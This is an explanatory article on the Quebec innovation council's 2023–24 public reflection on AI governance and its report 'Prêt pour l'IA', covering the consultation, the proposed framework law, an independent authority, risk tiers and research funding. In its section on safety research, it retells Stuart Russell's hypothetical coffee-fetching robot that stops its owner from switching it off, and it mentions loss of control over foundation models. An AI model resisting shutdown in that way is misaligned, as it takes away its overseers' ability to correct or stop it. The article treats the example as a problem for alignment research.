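# The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's public reflection on AI governance and its report "Prêt pour l'IA"

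## What was the reflection, and who took part in it?

Between April 2023 and January 2024, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (the Council), which advises the economy minister of the Canadian province of Quebec, consulted researchers, companies, unions, officials and members of the public on how the province should govern artificial intelligence. This exercise, which the Council called a *réflexion collective*, led to a report, *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI"), with 12 priority recommendations and 25 complementary ones. The first recommendation is to adopt a framework law on AI, which would set principles and powers and leave the detailed rules to later regulations. The report's main authors were Council staff members Sarah Gagnon-Turcotte, who directed the Council's work on the adoption of innovation and AI, and Réjean Roy, its strategic adviser on AI.

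### The Council and its mandate

Pierre Fitzgibbon, then Quebec's economy minister, announced the Council's creation on 10 December 2020. According to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Québec se dote d'un Conseil de l'innovation pour accompagner les entreprises* (2020), its purpose was to stimulate innovation in business and society, and Luc Sirois was named both its director general and chief innovator of Quebec. Sirois, an engineer by training with a Harvard MBA, still held both posts when McGill News (2023) profiled him, and he was still chief innovator in early December 2026, when he was a guest on 98.5 Montréal's *La culture d'innovation, c'est d'avoir le goût de se dépasser*. In the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Rapport d'impact 2021-2026* (2026), the Council still defines its role as advising the minister, who makes the decisions.

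The request for advice on AI came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which let anyone with a web browser try a capable language model. It also followed a March 2023 appeal by a large group of researchers and executives for a pause of at least six months in the development of advanced AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist associated with Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute in Montreal, was part of that group. *Prêt pour l'IA* (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024) opens its executive summary with the appeal and then moves directly to the government's decision to act.

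On 12 April the government held what it described as a non-partisan meeting of AI experts and elected members of the different parties. Fitzgibbon made the mandate official on 27 April, as the Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie announced in *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023). The Council was to coordinate working groups of experts, hold public forums and deliver recommendations, possibly that autumn. Fitzgibbon promised to publish what the groups produced and said the government would then decide the next steps.

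The choice of organiser was somewhat awkward because the Council exists to promote innovation. In January 2023 it had also taken in Forum IA Québec, an organisation for the province's AI sector (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2023). The ministry that gave the mandate was planning to spend 217.2 million dollars on AI measures under its innovation strategy. The Council still recommended a law rather than leaving the industry alone, which is fairly good evidence that its mission did not dictate its advice.

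### From the first meeting to the report

The Council and the ministry chose six themes together. The Council recruited 15 co-leads for these themes from the AI sector and civil society. The table combines the names and dates in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Rapport d'activités final* (2024).

| Theme | Co-leads | Sessions with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Governance framework for AI | Sophie Larivière-Mantha (Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, the engineers' professional order); Anne-Sophie Hulin (Université de Sherbrooke) | 2 workshops, 3 focus groups |
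| Investment in research and the private sector | Rémi Quirion (Fonds de recherche du Québec, the provincial research funder); Julien Billot (Scale AI, a federally backed innovation cluster); Luc Vinet (IVADO, a Montreal research consortium) | 4 workshops |
| Use of AI by the state | Kathy Malas (CISSS de la Montérégie-Ouest, a regional health authority); Monique Brodeur (Conseil supérieur de l'éducation); Robert Luong (Hydro-Québec) | 2 workshops |
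| Work and employment | Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin (Polytechnique Montréal and the research centre CIRANO); Éric Gingras (Centrale des syndicats du Québec, a union federation) | 2 workshops |
| Other societal impacts | Lyse Langlois (Obvia, an observatory on the social effects of AI); Jocelyn Maclure (the province's commission on ethics in science and technology); Sophie Fallaha (CEIMIA, an international centre of expertise on AI in Montreal) | 3 workshops, 1 focus group |
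| Quebec's role in international governance | Valérie Pisano (Mila); Catherine Régis (Université de Montréal and the Global Partnership on AI) | 1 workshop, 2 focus groups |

Work began on 12 May 2023 with a meeting of the Council and the co-leads. Over the following weeks they agreed on the scope of each theme and whom to invite. The workshops ran from 9 June to 2 October. Meanwhile, the Council's team wrote five background papers on subjects such as existing law and the use of AI in public administration. It also met with more than a dozen ministries, seven of which sent lists of their own reports and projects.

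The Council says nearly 250 experts took part. Its annexes list about 160 people it consulted, some 45 officials from public bodies in Quebec and Ottawa, and the 15 co-leads, so the total seems to include civil servants as well as outside experts. Participants came from union federations, the main employers' council, the privacy and financial markets regulators, hospitals, a coalition for cultural diversity, and companies including IBM and Ubisoft, but the annexes do not list Bengio.

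The public could take part through a questionnaire and a forum. The questionnaire was open from 8 June to 14 July and received 422 valid contributions. The Council held the forum on 2 November at the Centre Mont-Royal in Montreal. Nearly 1,500 people registered, about 250 of whom came in person. The experts presented preliminary findings theme by theme and took questions, and the audience could add comments in an online chat and on a digital wall.

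The Council handed its report to the government in January 2024, a little later than planned. It presented the recommendations publicly on 5 February, according to a statement issued that day by the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec (2024), whose president had co-led the governance theme.

### Mila and the other researchers

Mila formally took part through the theme on Quebec's international role. Its president, Pisano, led that group with Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, and Justine Gauthier, Mila's director of corporate and legal affairs, who was not one of the 15 co-leads. They held their workshop at Mila on 12 June. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le rôle du Québec dans l'encadrement international de l'IA* (2024) lists nine people consulted, including Canada's representative to the OECD and a science officer from the British consulate. Two of the nine, Fallaha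 and Luong, co-led other themes, and a third ran Mila's "AI for humanity" programme.

The participants came from a small circle, and they acknowledged that Quebec's standing abroad rests on a few people such as Bengio, a few organisations such as Mila, and the Montreal Declaration. The Declaration is a set of ten principles for responsible AI, developed with experts and citizens in 2017 and 2018 through an earlier attempt at the kind of open deliberation the Council was now organising. Five years on, participants thought its benefits for Quebec were fading because other countries and international bodies had been writing their own norms. They also admitted that nobody had a full picture of which Quebecers sat in which international institutions, or what they did there. The participants knew the subject from the inside, but they also stood to benefit from more support for Quebec's presence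 abroad, since some of it would go to organisations like theirs.

The same is true of the investment theme, whose three co-leads all came from bodies that distribute or receive public money for research and innovation. Two prominent machine-learning researchers with posts at Google, Hugo Larochelle of the Université de Montréal and Doina Precup of McGill University, contributed to that theme but not to the governance theme. The governance group included computer scientists such as Foutse Khomh of Polytechnique Montréal and Sébastien Gambs of the Université du Québec à Montréal, but jurists and regulators made up much of it.

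Maclure, a philosopher at McGill, took part as president of the province's commission on ethics in science and technology. He, Langlois and Fallaha led the theme on societal impacts, which included workshops on democracy, arts and culture, and the environment on three consecutive days in August. The three also wrote their own report, which opens the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Les autres impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024). Only some themes had a report by their co-leads, so outsiders can follow the reasoning behind those themes much better than the others.

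### Who answered the questionnaire, and what they wanted

The call for contributions was open to anyone, and the Council advertised it in the newspapers *La Presse* and *Le Devoir*. The advertisements and posts appeared on screens about 586,000 times and led to about 6,300 visits to the web page and 601 submissions. The Council's team discarded incomplete questionnaires, duplicates and submissions under false names, which left 422.

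The respondents were unrepresentative of Quebec's population. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Analyse des contributions publiques* (2023) reports that 89% had a university degree, compared with 34% of the general population, and 82% worked full time, compared with 53%. 29% described themselves as specialists in AI and another 53% as specialists in some other field. Montreal was overrepresented, and nobody responded from the remote Côte-Nord region. About 23% responded on behalf of an organisation, ranging from the pharmacists' professional order to AI Governance and Safety Canada, which works on the risks of advanced AI. The Council also noticed a surge of contributions from the arts when SODEC, the province's agency for cultural industries, passed the call on.

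Most respondents (68%) expected AI to improve their own lives within five years, while 21% expected it to make them worse. When asked to pick up to three main risks, they most often chose the manipulation of public opinion (20% of all choices) and threats to the security of people, institutions and nations (19%). Jobs accounted for 7% of choices and the environment for 4%. But a fifth of the 365 respondents who wrote at length on one of the six themes chose employment. Many of them were artists who feared that AI would use their work without consent and then replace them.

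Respondents' answers on regulation depended on the question. When they had to choose one approach for the government, 34.8% chose legal liability for AI applications, the most popular option, while 14.5% chose audits and 14.2% chose standards and certification. When asked how to reduce risks, 52.4% wanted the government to identify potentially risky applications and regulate them according to the gravity of the risk, without banning them outright. Many added that the approaches were compatible and that Quebec should combine them. A few wanted no regulation, a few wanted a general moratorium, and some compared AI to the nuclear threat. Under nearly every option, some respondents doubted that the government had the skill to regulate AI.

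Comfort with heavy use of AI varied by sector. Between 78% and 82% accepted it in transport, energy and natural resources, compared with 36% to 56% in education, the media, the arts, immigration and justice. Between 80% and 85% judged each proposed government action urgent or very urgent, except the promotion of scientific and technical studies, at 55%.

### How far the method reaches

None of these percentages measures public opinion, as the Council said in its analysis. It wanted ideas and arguments from well-informed people, and the 422 contributions, totalling nearly 100,000 words, are useful for that purpose. The questionnaire is a poor way to check the experts' views against the public's, because more than four-fifths of respondents were specialists of some kind. Where respondents agreed with workshop participants, it was largely agreement among educated people with a professional interest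 in the subject.

The invited experts also had more influence than the respondents. They met in working groups, some of them more than once, and one stated aim of the workshops was to draft preliminary recommendations. Respondents filled in a form, and the Council's staff grouped their answers by idea and passed a summary to the co-leads. That summary dates from October 2023, the month of the last workshops, although the co-leads may have seen results earlier.

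The forum came later still. Diane Poitras of Quebec's privacy regulator told federal parliamentarians that it was meant to test the expert groups' preliminary findings and gather feedback (openparliament.ca). The Council and the co-leads held three of their four working sessions on the recommendations before the forum, on 29 and 30 September and 18 October, and the fourth after it, on 27 November. The public could still have changed the text, but the published record does not show whether it did, because it does not link any recommendation to a comment from the floor.

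The Council's final activity report presented the process as an open and democratic one that other nations might copy. In his preface to *Prêt pour l'IA*, Sirois called its scale unequalled in the world but offered no comparison. The process can fairly be called open, since the Council published the names of participants, the meeting dates, notes from the workshops and the contributions of everyone who consented, which is more than many government consultations do. Calling it democratic is harder to defend, because the organisers chose the experts, nobody drew citizens by lot or took a vote, and only one of the "public forums" in the original plan took place. Nobody counted opinions either, so readers cannot know how many of the people consulted supported the framework law, or how strongly anyone objected to it.

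The reflection could establish only that it had heard from a wide range of organised interests, and that many knowledgeable people thought existing rules were insufficient. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy seem to have recognised this limit. They asked that the law go through its own rigorous democratic process, with citizens, workers and professionals taking part, to build a solid consensus.

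## What AI law did the report propose, and what did others make of it?

### What existing law leaves open

AI in Quebec was already subject to human rights, civil liability, administrative and privacy law when Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy argued for a new law. But no statute dealt with AI in general, and the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec had called the existing rules fragmented in its survey of them, *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'IA* (2023).

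Discrimination illustrates the problem. A rejected job applicant who suspects that an algorithm treated her unfairly has to prove it, but she cannot see how the system works. Even its developers may be unable to explain a particular result, which specialists call the "black box" problem. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy found that the law did not clearly define how victims of biased algorithms could prove their case, what recourse they had or how they could be compensated. They also found it unclear which parties, from developer to user, were liable, and how far professionals were responsible for the AI they used.

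Privacy law partly fills these gaps. Under Law 25, a reform that Quebec adopted in 2021, an organisation that makes a decision about someone solely by automated processing of personal information must tell that person. On request, it must also explain the main reasons, and it must let the person comment to an employee who can review the decision. Anne-Sophie Hulin and Sophie Larivière-Mantha, who co-led the governance theme, wrote in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle* that the protection covers only fully automated decisions, so a company may be able to avoid it by having an employee approve the machine's recommendation. Members of their group also noted that the law had no rules on the quality of training data, the scraping of data from websites or the designers of AI systems.

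A legislature could fix such gaps one at a time. Ontario did this for hiring, and since January 2026 employers there have had to disclose their use of AI to screen, assess or select applicants. *Trouver le juste équilibre*, by the Canadian law firm Osler, adds that general laws already cover many of the potential harms. The governance group had considered relying on the courts to adapt existing law, but thought the courts would move slowly and unevenly and that elected politicians should settle these questions. That is a good argument against relying on courts alone, but a weaker one against Ontario's approach, since elected politicians pass those statutes too. The better argument for a framework law is consistency. Regulators in different sectors wanted guidance, and the group hoped that one set of principles would keep their rules from diverging.

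### A law built on principles

In its first priority recommendation (RP-1), the Council asked the government to begin work without delay on a framework law dedicated to the development and deployment of AI. The Council set no date for adopting the law. The chapter's introduction mistakenly quotes the labour law recommendation as RP-1, but the boxed recommendation and the executive summary both use RP-1 for the framework law.

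The law would start with principles to guide public bodies and companies and to help people interpret other rules on AI. Participants generally wanted it to draw heavily on the Montreal Declaration, whose principles include well-being, privacy, equity, prudence and responsibility. But the Declaration is voluntary, and Poitras of the privacy regulator, who belonged to the governance group, told federal parliamentarians that this had its limits and that Quebec needed at least a framework law with principles, according to openparliament.ca. Officials and businesses also found the Declaration hard to put into practice. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy pointed to a model code as a possible solution. Researchers and professional orders had drafted it to turn the Declaration's principles into specific amendments to the codes of ethics of health professions.

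The second complementary recommendation (RC-2) is to make transparency one of the law's principles. Transparency is not among the Declaration's ten headings, although UNESCO and the OECD include it in theirs. In practice, it could mean that people have a right to be told explicitly when they are dealing with an AI system in a service from a public body or a company. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also thought that mandatory labels on AI-generated content were becoming a key defence against deepfakes.

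This right is the most concrete in the chapter, but it would do little for the rejected job applicant. She would know that an algorithm had assessed her but still be unable to prove discrimination. The governance group had suggested to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec that the law lighten or reverse the burden of proof for people who say AI has harmed them, which would be more useful. It also wanted the law to recognise harm to groups, including those that human rights law does not currently protect. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy referred readers to the group's report for further recommendations but did not include these ideas in their chapter.

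They did adopt the group's position on scope. The law would apply to public bodies, companies and individuals, whether they develop, distribute or use AI. The federal bill, AIDA, which never became law, would have covered only private-sector organisations engaged in international and interprovincial trade, according to the law firm BLG's *Ready for AI*. Leaving out the state was a serious omission, because police forces and government departments can misuse AI as easily as companies can. In a brief to a House of Commons committee, AI Governance and Safety Canada also listed government among the gaps in AIDA, along with political parties and open-source systems.

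### Four levels of risk and an exception

Since AI has many uses, the Council preferred to regulate the uses rather than the technology, with stricter rules where the risk was greater. Its risk scale closely follows the European Union's.

| Level of risk | What the law would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Ban the use | Scoring citizens on their behaviour |
| High | Impose binding rules | Biometric identification in aviation |
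| Limited | Require basic transparency | A chatbot that serves customers |
| Minimal or none | Add no particular controls | A tool for booking restaurant tables |

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy admitted that it would be extremely difficult to foresee all the risks of AI, and hard to measure or classify them, but said the success of the whole framework would depend on doing so. Their own examples show the difficulty. They treated diagnosis by generative AI as high-risk. But they thought preliminary screening for skin cancer seemed less risky and mentioned it alongside software for staff schedules, although a screening tool that misses a melanoma can do far more harm than a bad schedule.

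The governance group had offered the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec some criteria for deciding such cases. Regulators could ask whether a system affects one group disproportionately, whether people can escape its results, how unequal the parties are and how hard the damage would be to correct. The group also reported an objection to the approach itself, which is that regulators who treat bias as a normal feature of AI may weigh it against the expected economic benefits and come to tolerate even serious harm. The final report's chapter on governance includes neither the criteria nor the objection.

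Classifying AI systems by use does not work for foundation models, such as GPT-3 or LLaMA, because people can adapt them to a wide range of tasks. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy therefore made an exception for very capable foundation models, and for any that might one day reach "general AI". They wrote that caution could require specific rules for these systems to avoid a loss of control.

They did not say what those rules should be. Their chapter contains no threshold of computing power or capability, no licence and no test that a developer would have to pass before releasing a model. They also did not explain how a loss of control might happen. The governance group went a little further in its advice to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, noting that errors in a foundation model carry over into every application built on it. It added that if many organisations use the same model, they may act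 alike at the same moment, which could destabilise financial markets. It also noted that these models have abilities their designers did not plan and cannot easily predict. Only this last point bears directly on control. For the danger itself, the group cited a May 2023 blog post by Bengio on how harmful AIs could arise.

The exception makes sense as classification, but the Council did too little to explain the danger or how Quebec could reduce it. American companies developed all the models the Council gave as examples. Quebec could set conditions for using them in the province, but would have little influence over how companies train and test them elsewhere, and control could fail at that stage.

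### The independent authority

Under RP-2, an authority independent of the executive would apply the law. The government could create a new body or choose an existing one. Its staff would carry out inspections, certify systems, handle complaints and impose administrative penalties. They would also track developments in the technology, educate the public and help organisations comply.

The authority would also have a role in making regulations, because Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy expected a specialised body to reclassify AI systems more quickly as their capabilities grew. It is unclear how large that role would be. RP-2 refers to a power to recommend and draw up regulations, which could mean only drafting them for ministers. Elsewhere in the chapter, the authors favour delegating regulatory power "at least in part", while the governance group wanted a body that could adopt regulations itself.

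They took two existing bodies as models. The AMF (Autorité des marchés financiers) regulates Quebec's financial sector under many statutes, several of which give it specific powers to make regulations. The Office des professions oversees the professions under the Professional Code, a framework law that works with 25 more specific laws. The AMF shows that Quebec already trusts an expert body with wide powers, and the Code shows how a general law can support detailed rules for different fields. But finance and the professions have fairly clear boundaries, while an AI authority would work in nearly every sector, usually alongside an existing regulator.

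To deal with this, the Council proposed "network governance". The authority would coordinate the privacy regulator, the human rights commission, the ombudsman, the consumer protection office and the AMF, and would help them update their rules and run investigations. It might also direct their work on AI. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy did not say who would have the final say if, for example, the AMF disagreed with the authority about a bank's credit-scoring system.

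Hulin and Larivière-Mantha told the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec that some members of the governance group had other doubts. These members feared that the authority would be expensive, partly because inspection, complaints and penalties would need separate teams. They also worried about slow administration and duplication between Quebec and Ottawa. The group recommended the authority anyway, and called for enough money to make it effective. The final report contains no cost estimate and leaves the question to later work.

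The authority could use audits as one of its tools. An auditor checks a system against agreed standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and may then certify it. The audit can cover technical qualities such as reliability, or effects in a particular field such as elections. The government would have to decide who may carry out audits, when to require them and which standards to use. The governance group also wanted the law to presume that organisations comply with it if they meet technical standards at least as strict as the law's own requirements. It recognised that this presumption would help companies in disputes, and would have to be balanced by making it easier for victims to prove their case. It also noted that industry dominates the bodies that write the standards, and that human rights are not their main concern.

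The Council also liked regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a technology on a small scale and for a limited time, under a regulator's supervision and with exemptions from some rules. Canada's securities regulators already run one for financial technology. Regulators can also use a sandbox to see whether their rules suit the new product.

A regulator with this much power and no minister in charge raises a problem of accountability. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy acknowledged this and proposed public consultation on every draft regulation. They said the framework law could also provide for periodic reviews of the authority's statutes, but did not say who would do them. The governance group had wanted members of the National Assembly, Quebec's parliament, to review the law, the regulations and the authority's decisions.

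Two complementary recommendations would help more people follow what the authority did. RC-3 would create a permanent forum for the AI sector, regulators and civil society, modelled on the consultation forum of Quebec's health and welfare commissioner. That forum's 18 citizens and nine experts serve three-year terms and meet three to five times a year. RC-4 would train provincial and municipal officials and regulators' staff to make better decisions about AI. Both are sensible, but neither provides much of a check on the authority, especially as it might run the forum itself. A parliamentary committee on AI would be a stronger check, and "Prêt pour l'IA" mentions that possibility but does not formally recommend it.

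### The cost to small firms

In RC-1 the Council set four objectives for the framework: democratic roots, priority for the protection of Quebecers, responsible innovation, and flexible governance through a network of regulators. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy insisted that Quebec could have both protection and innovation, though the two can conflict. They cited Michael Porter, an expert on industrial strategy, who argued that well-designed environmental rules can encourage innovations that cut costs or improve products. For example, Dutch rules on farm chemicals led flower growers to move to closed systems, in which flowers grow in water and rock wool and need less fertiliser and pesticide. This shows that regulation can help innovation, but it is weak evidence that regulation would help AI start-ups in Montreal innovate.

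In Quebec, many small and medium-sized firms said they were already struggling to comply with the new privacy rules because they lacked the skills and money. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy therefore wanted any new burden to come with support for small firms. They also wanted penalties to vary, to deter the technology giants without discouraging start-ups from setting up in the province.

The risk scale would exempt many firms entirely, since many AI products would fall into the lowest category. But a five-person company that makes a high-risk medical tool would face binding rules from the start, and a smaller fine for breaking them would not reduce the cost of complying. The company would need the promised support, whose cost the authors did not estimate.

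### Quebec's powers and other governments' rules

To address whether the constitution allows Quebec to pass such a law, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy relied on Benoît Pelletier, a constitutional scholar and former Quebec minister. Pelletier argued in September 2023 in Policy Options, the magazine of the Institute for Research on Public Policy (IRPP), that AI has a "dual aspect", meaning that both levels of government can regulate it. In his view, Ottawa can use its powers over trade and criminal law, and the provinces can use theirs over property, civil rights and local matters.

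Pelletier also rejected two arguments for leaving AI to the federal Parliament alone. The constitution gives Parliament any subject outside provincial powers, but he saw AI as a collection of existing federal and provincial subjects rather than a new one. Parliament can also legislate on matters of national concern, but the Supreme Court requires such a matter to be single, distinct and indivisible, and he thought AI was not.

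Pelletier was a member of the governance group, so the Council was citing one of its own advisers. His conclusion is still plausible, because Quebec had already regulated automated decisions through its privacy law, and AIDA would probably not have applied to a system that a company developed, sold and used entirely within the province. Practical difficulties arise when a product has to meet the rules of several governments at once.

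For this reason, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy wanted Quebec's law to fit with federal law and international standards and to avoid creating trade barriers. They added that the rules did not have to be identical, and that Quebec could go further than others. The governance group considered the European Union's AI Act the most promising model, partly because it would influence the world market. All 27 member states approved the Act in February 2024 (Obvia, 2024), just after the Council handed in its report.

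Lawyers at BLG praised the Council's rigour but warned that another bill would be hard to reconcile with the draft laws under study elsewhere. The Council's preference for common standards would reduce this problem but not remove it, because companies would have to check separately for each requirement that went beyond the federal or European rules.

### Lahcen Fatah and the CSN respond

Lahcen Fatah, an ethicist of technology who teaches at Polytechnique Montréal, welcomed the prospect of a Quebec law but warned the province not to repeat Ottawa's mistakes. Policy Options published his article, *Quebec can become a leader in responsible artificial intelligence*, on 4 April 2024. He criticised the federal government for preparing the first version of AIDA without consultation. He also criticised the Council's public forum, which he described as a series of speeches with a few brief questions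 from the audience. The Council's best answer is that it wanted citizens to take part at every stage of preparing the law, though Fatah's complaint is a reason to ask what taking part would involve.

Like the Council, Fatah, writing in Policy Options, wanted the law to cover public bodies and ban social scoring. He was stricter about biometric recognition, which he wanted to prohibit when it may infringe rights, while the Council classed biometric identification as high-risk. He also wanted specific penalties for creating or spreading malicious deepfakes, which would do more than labels to deter people who don't intend to label their deepfakes.

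The governance group also told the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec that AIDA, the federal bill, left its central term, "high-impact system", for later regulations to define, without setting a deadline for those regulations or obliging the government to make them. This fault is harder for the Council to avoid, because its framework law would also leave much of the detail to regulations, and neither the group nor the final report proposed a deadline. The group did want the law itself to contain criteria for classifying systems, which would have helped. Under the Council's proposal, an independent authority would draft the regulations after public consultation, whereas AIDA reserved that power for the executive. This would improve the process for making regulations, but it would not guarantee that the authority produced any.

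The CSN (Confédération des syndicats nationaux), a Quebec union federation, responded on the day the report came out. It broadly welcomed the recommendations and wanted a framework law as soon as possible, but demanded that unions and workers have a central role in drafting and applying it. Its president, Caroline Senneville, argued that the outcome would depend mostly on how the authority applied the law, and that unions should share in those decisions because AI affects workers first. She also called for a right to a human decision, as in European data protection law. Quebec's Law 25 provides a weaker right, the chance to comment to an employee.

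Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy named workers among those who should help prepare the law, and the forum in RC-3 would include civil society. But they did not reserve a place for unions in either, and they wanted the authority to consult interested groups rather than give them a share in its decisions. If the authority gave unions a share, employers and technology companies would have grounds to ask for one too.

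## What did the report recommend on AI safety, research, work and the state's own use of AI?

Only two of the Council's 12 priority recommendations concern the framework law and the authority that would apply it. In most of the other ten, the Council asked the government to spend money, train people or build something. Five (RP-6 to RP-10) concern research, companies, computing power and data. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy argued that a law would not be enough, because Quebec also needed safer technology and people who knew how to use it.

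### Research on safety

In RP-6, the Council asked the government to invest significantly in AI research, especially in the humanities and social sciences. It singled out safety, the effects of AI on society and the conditions for adopting it successfully. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy treated both unreliable systems and criminal misuse as safety problems. Self-driving cars handle rare events badly, such as a deer on the road or sudden fog, and in California employees of the robotaxi company Cruise had to step in remotely every four to eight kilometres on average. Criminals could use AI to commit fraud or make biological weapons. Researchers would also have to develop reliable ways to evaluate AI systems and certify that they work as they should.

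The remaining problem is alignment, which means making a system do what people really want. To explain it, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy retold the myth of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his daughter to gold by embracing her. They also used the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot whose job is to fetch coffee every morning, and which might prevent its owner from switching it off because it could then no longer fetch coffee.

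They used both stories to show why people must define an AI system's objectives carefully, but the stories illustrate different failures. Midas asked for the wrong thing and got it, so a more careful wish would have saved him. The robot's owner asked for something harmless, but a machine can pursue almost any goal better if it stays on, so describing the coffee more carefully would not make the robot accept being switched off. The robot example is more relevant to the loss of control that led the Council to make an exception for foundation models.

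Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also defined alignment in two ways. In their main text, an aligned system follows the true intentions or preferences of its designers. In the box about Midas, it respects human rights, human needs and social values. An app that keeps teenagers scrolling all night could easily meet the first definition and fail the second. The Council's emphasis on the humanities and social sciences fits the second definition, since philosophers and lawyers can help decide what a system ought to do. They are less likely to work out how to make a very capable system do it, so RP-6 could divert money from the technical problem that the coffee robot illustrates.

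RP-6 doesn't specify an amount of funding or reserve a share for safety. Quebec had put about 800 million dollars into AI since 2017, and Ottawa had committed another 500 million, but Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy thought existing research funding covered only a fraction of the problems. For comparison, they cited 140 million dollars for seven American research institutes and 90 million for British work on reliable and safe AI. They also wanted research on management, marketing and training, so a government could follow RP-6 fully and still spend very little on safety.

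The researchers the Council consulted had somewhat different priorities. According to the Council's *Le cadre des investissements en recherche et dans le secteur privé*, one participant estimated that the humanities and social sciences received just 1% of the state's investment in AI. Another said that some key researchers at Obvia received 5,600 dollars a year. But the group considered longer programmes, ideally of three to seven years, more important than larger budgets. It also suggested requiring applicants for AI research grants to consider the environmental, economic, ethical, legal and social effects of their projects.

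The Council adopted this last idea and extended it to government tenders and to public support for companies' research. It is one of the more useful proposals for safety, because the government could apply it to everyone who wants public money without a new law. Its value would depend on how strict the criteria were and whether anyone checked the answers.

### Computing power and a "CERN" for AI

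Universities and governments have far less computing power than companies such as Google and Amazon. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy saw this as a problem for safety as well as for business, since researchers and regulators need powerful machines to test the large companies' systems, find their biases and protect them against attack. In RP-8, the Council therefore recommended more support for Quebec's computing facilities, such as Calcul Québec, which serves researchers. It also wanted Quebec to help create an international centre modelled on CERN, the European laboratory where countries share the cost of particle accelerators.

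Member governments would pool their computing power at several sites, so the network could survive a breakdown, a cyberattack or a natural disaster. One site would be in Quebec, where the cold climate makes cooling cheaper and hydroelectricity provides clean power. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy expected the centre to cost billions of dollars and its members to share the cost. They noted that Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain already supported CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories that planned to buy shared equipment.

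The thematic group on Quebec's international role had been more ambitious, wanting Quebec to lead the project and bring the centre to Montreal. It suggested Sweden, Norway and New Zealand as possible partners. It told the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec that such a centre was probably the only way for places like Quebec to rival the American giants. As an example, it described a plan by LAION, a German non-profit, for a public facility with 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train AI models. Participating countries would supervise the facility, and all the research would be public. Researchers would need different levels of authorisation, as in biology laboratories.

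Some members of the group worried about Quebec's electricity supply, because these machines use so much power. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy left this concern out of their case for the centre and listed hydroelectricity only as an advantage. That was too optimistic, since clean electricity can still run short.

The centre could also make AI less safe. The machines that researchers use to test a powerful model can also train a more powerful one, and the Council wanted the centre to support ambitious new systems for health and education as well. It did not propose how to divide the computing time. If the centre followed LAION's plan and published everything, it could also give powerful models to the criminals whom safety research is supposed to stop. The case for shared computing is strongest for testing, and the Council could have recommended a smaller facility only for that.

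The same group also wanted to revive an older plan for an international body to settle disputes about AI, again in Montreal. That plan had eventually led to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. The group's more modest proposals to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec included a map of Quebecers active in international AI work and a monitoring unit in the province's ministry of international relations. In RC-19, the Council recommended a strategy for taking part in work on rules and standards. This would help because few Quebec companies can afford to send staff to the meetings where ISO writes its standards.

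### Promoting an industry and restraining it

Nearly 600 companies in Quebec sold AI products or services. In RP-7, the Council asked the government to help them develop and sell tools that make AI safer, evaluate its quality or certify it. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggested widening an existing grant programme to cover projects with experts in law, ethics or psychology. Such projects could produce an audit method as well as software. This would be a good use of public money if the tools worked, but a company that certifies its customers' systems has a reason to be lenient, and RP-7 does not address this conflict of interest.

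The Council wanted to restrain the AI industry and also to help it grow. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy cited an estimate by the consulting firm PwC that wide adoption of AI could raise Quebec's productivity by 12% and its economic output by 15% by 2035. They found it worrying that 70% of Quebec companies saw no need for AI in their operations, and treated this as a sign that managers knew too little about it, though some of those managers may have been right about their own businesses.

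Participants in the investment theme were more inclined to promote AI. They told the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec that public discussion focused too much on the risks, and some warned that too many rules could hold back creativity. The research group proposed courses to help journalists report on AI in a more balanced way, because negative coverage could harm innovation.

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy replied with Porter's argument that good rules can spur innovation. In his example, a rule pushed Dutch flower growers to use less fertiliser and pesticide, which saved them money. But an AI company that removes bias from its hiring software bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to job applicants, who are not its customers.

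Porter's argument is stronger for the tools in RP-7. If the law required audits, companies would have to buy them, and Quebec firms with early experience could sell them abroad. The argument is weakest for the most dangerous systems, because the safe choice may be not to build or release them, and there may be no better product to sell. The Council also wanted subsidies for safety tools and help for small firms with compliance costs, which suggests that it did not expect the benefits of good rules to cover their costs.

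### Work and education

In RP-3, the Council asked the government to review and modernise labour law and social policy. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy feared that employers would use AI to watch workers' every move, and that workers would lose skills, autonomy and bargaining power. They thought women were particularly exposed because women often hold jobs that are easier to automate. They wanted a safety net for people who could not retrain, but did not propose any specific benefit or any limit on surveillance.

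For more detail on surveillance, RC-5 relies on an earlier report about managing workers by algorithm, written by the province's commission on ethics in science and technology. In RC-6, the Council proposed that the Commission des partenaires du marché du travail, which advises the government on employment, host a permanent discussion of AI's effects on work. Unions could take part, but this would not give them the share in the AI authority's decisions that the CSN wanted.

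Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy argued that technology does not always destroy jobs, using the example of accountants, who feared the spreadsheet in the 1980s but then used it to offer better services. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because accountants could still sell their judgement, while an actor who dubs films may have little left to sell once a studio can generate the voice.

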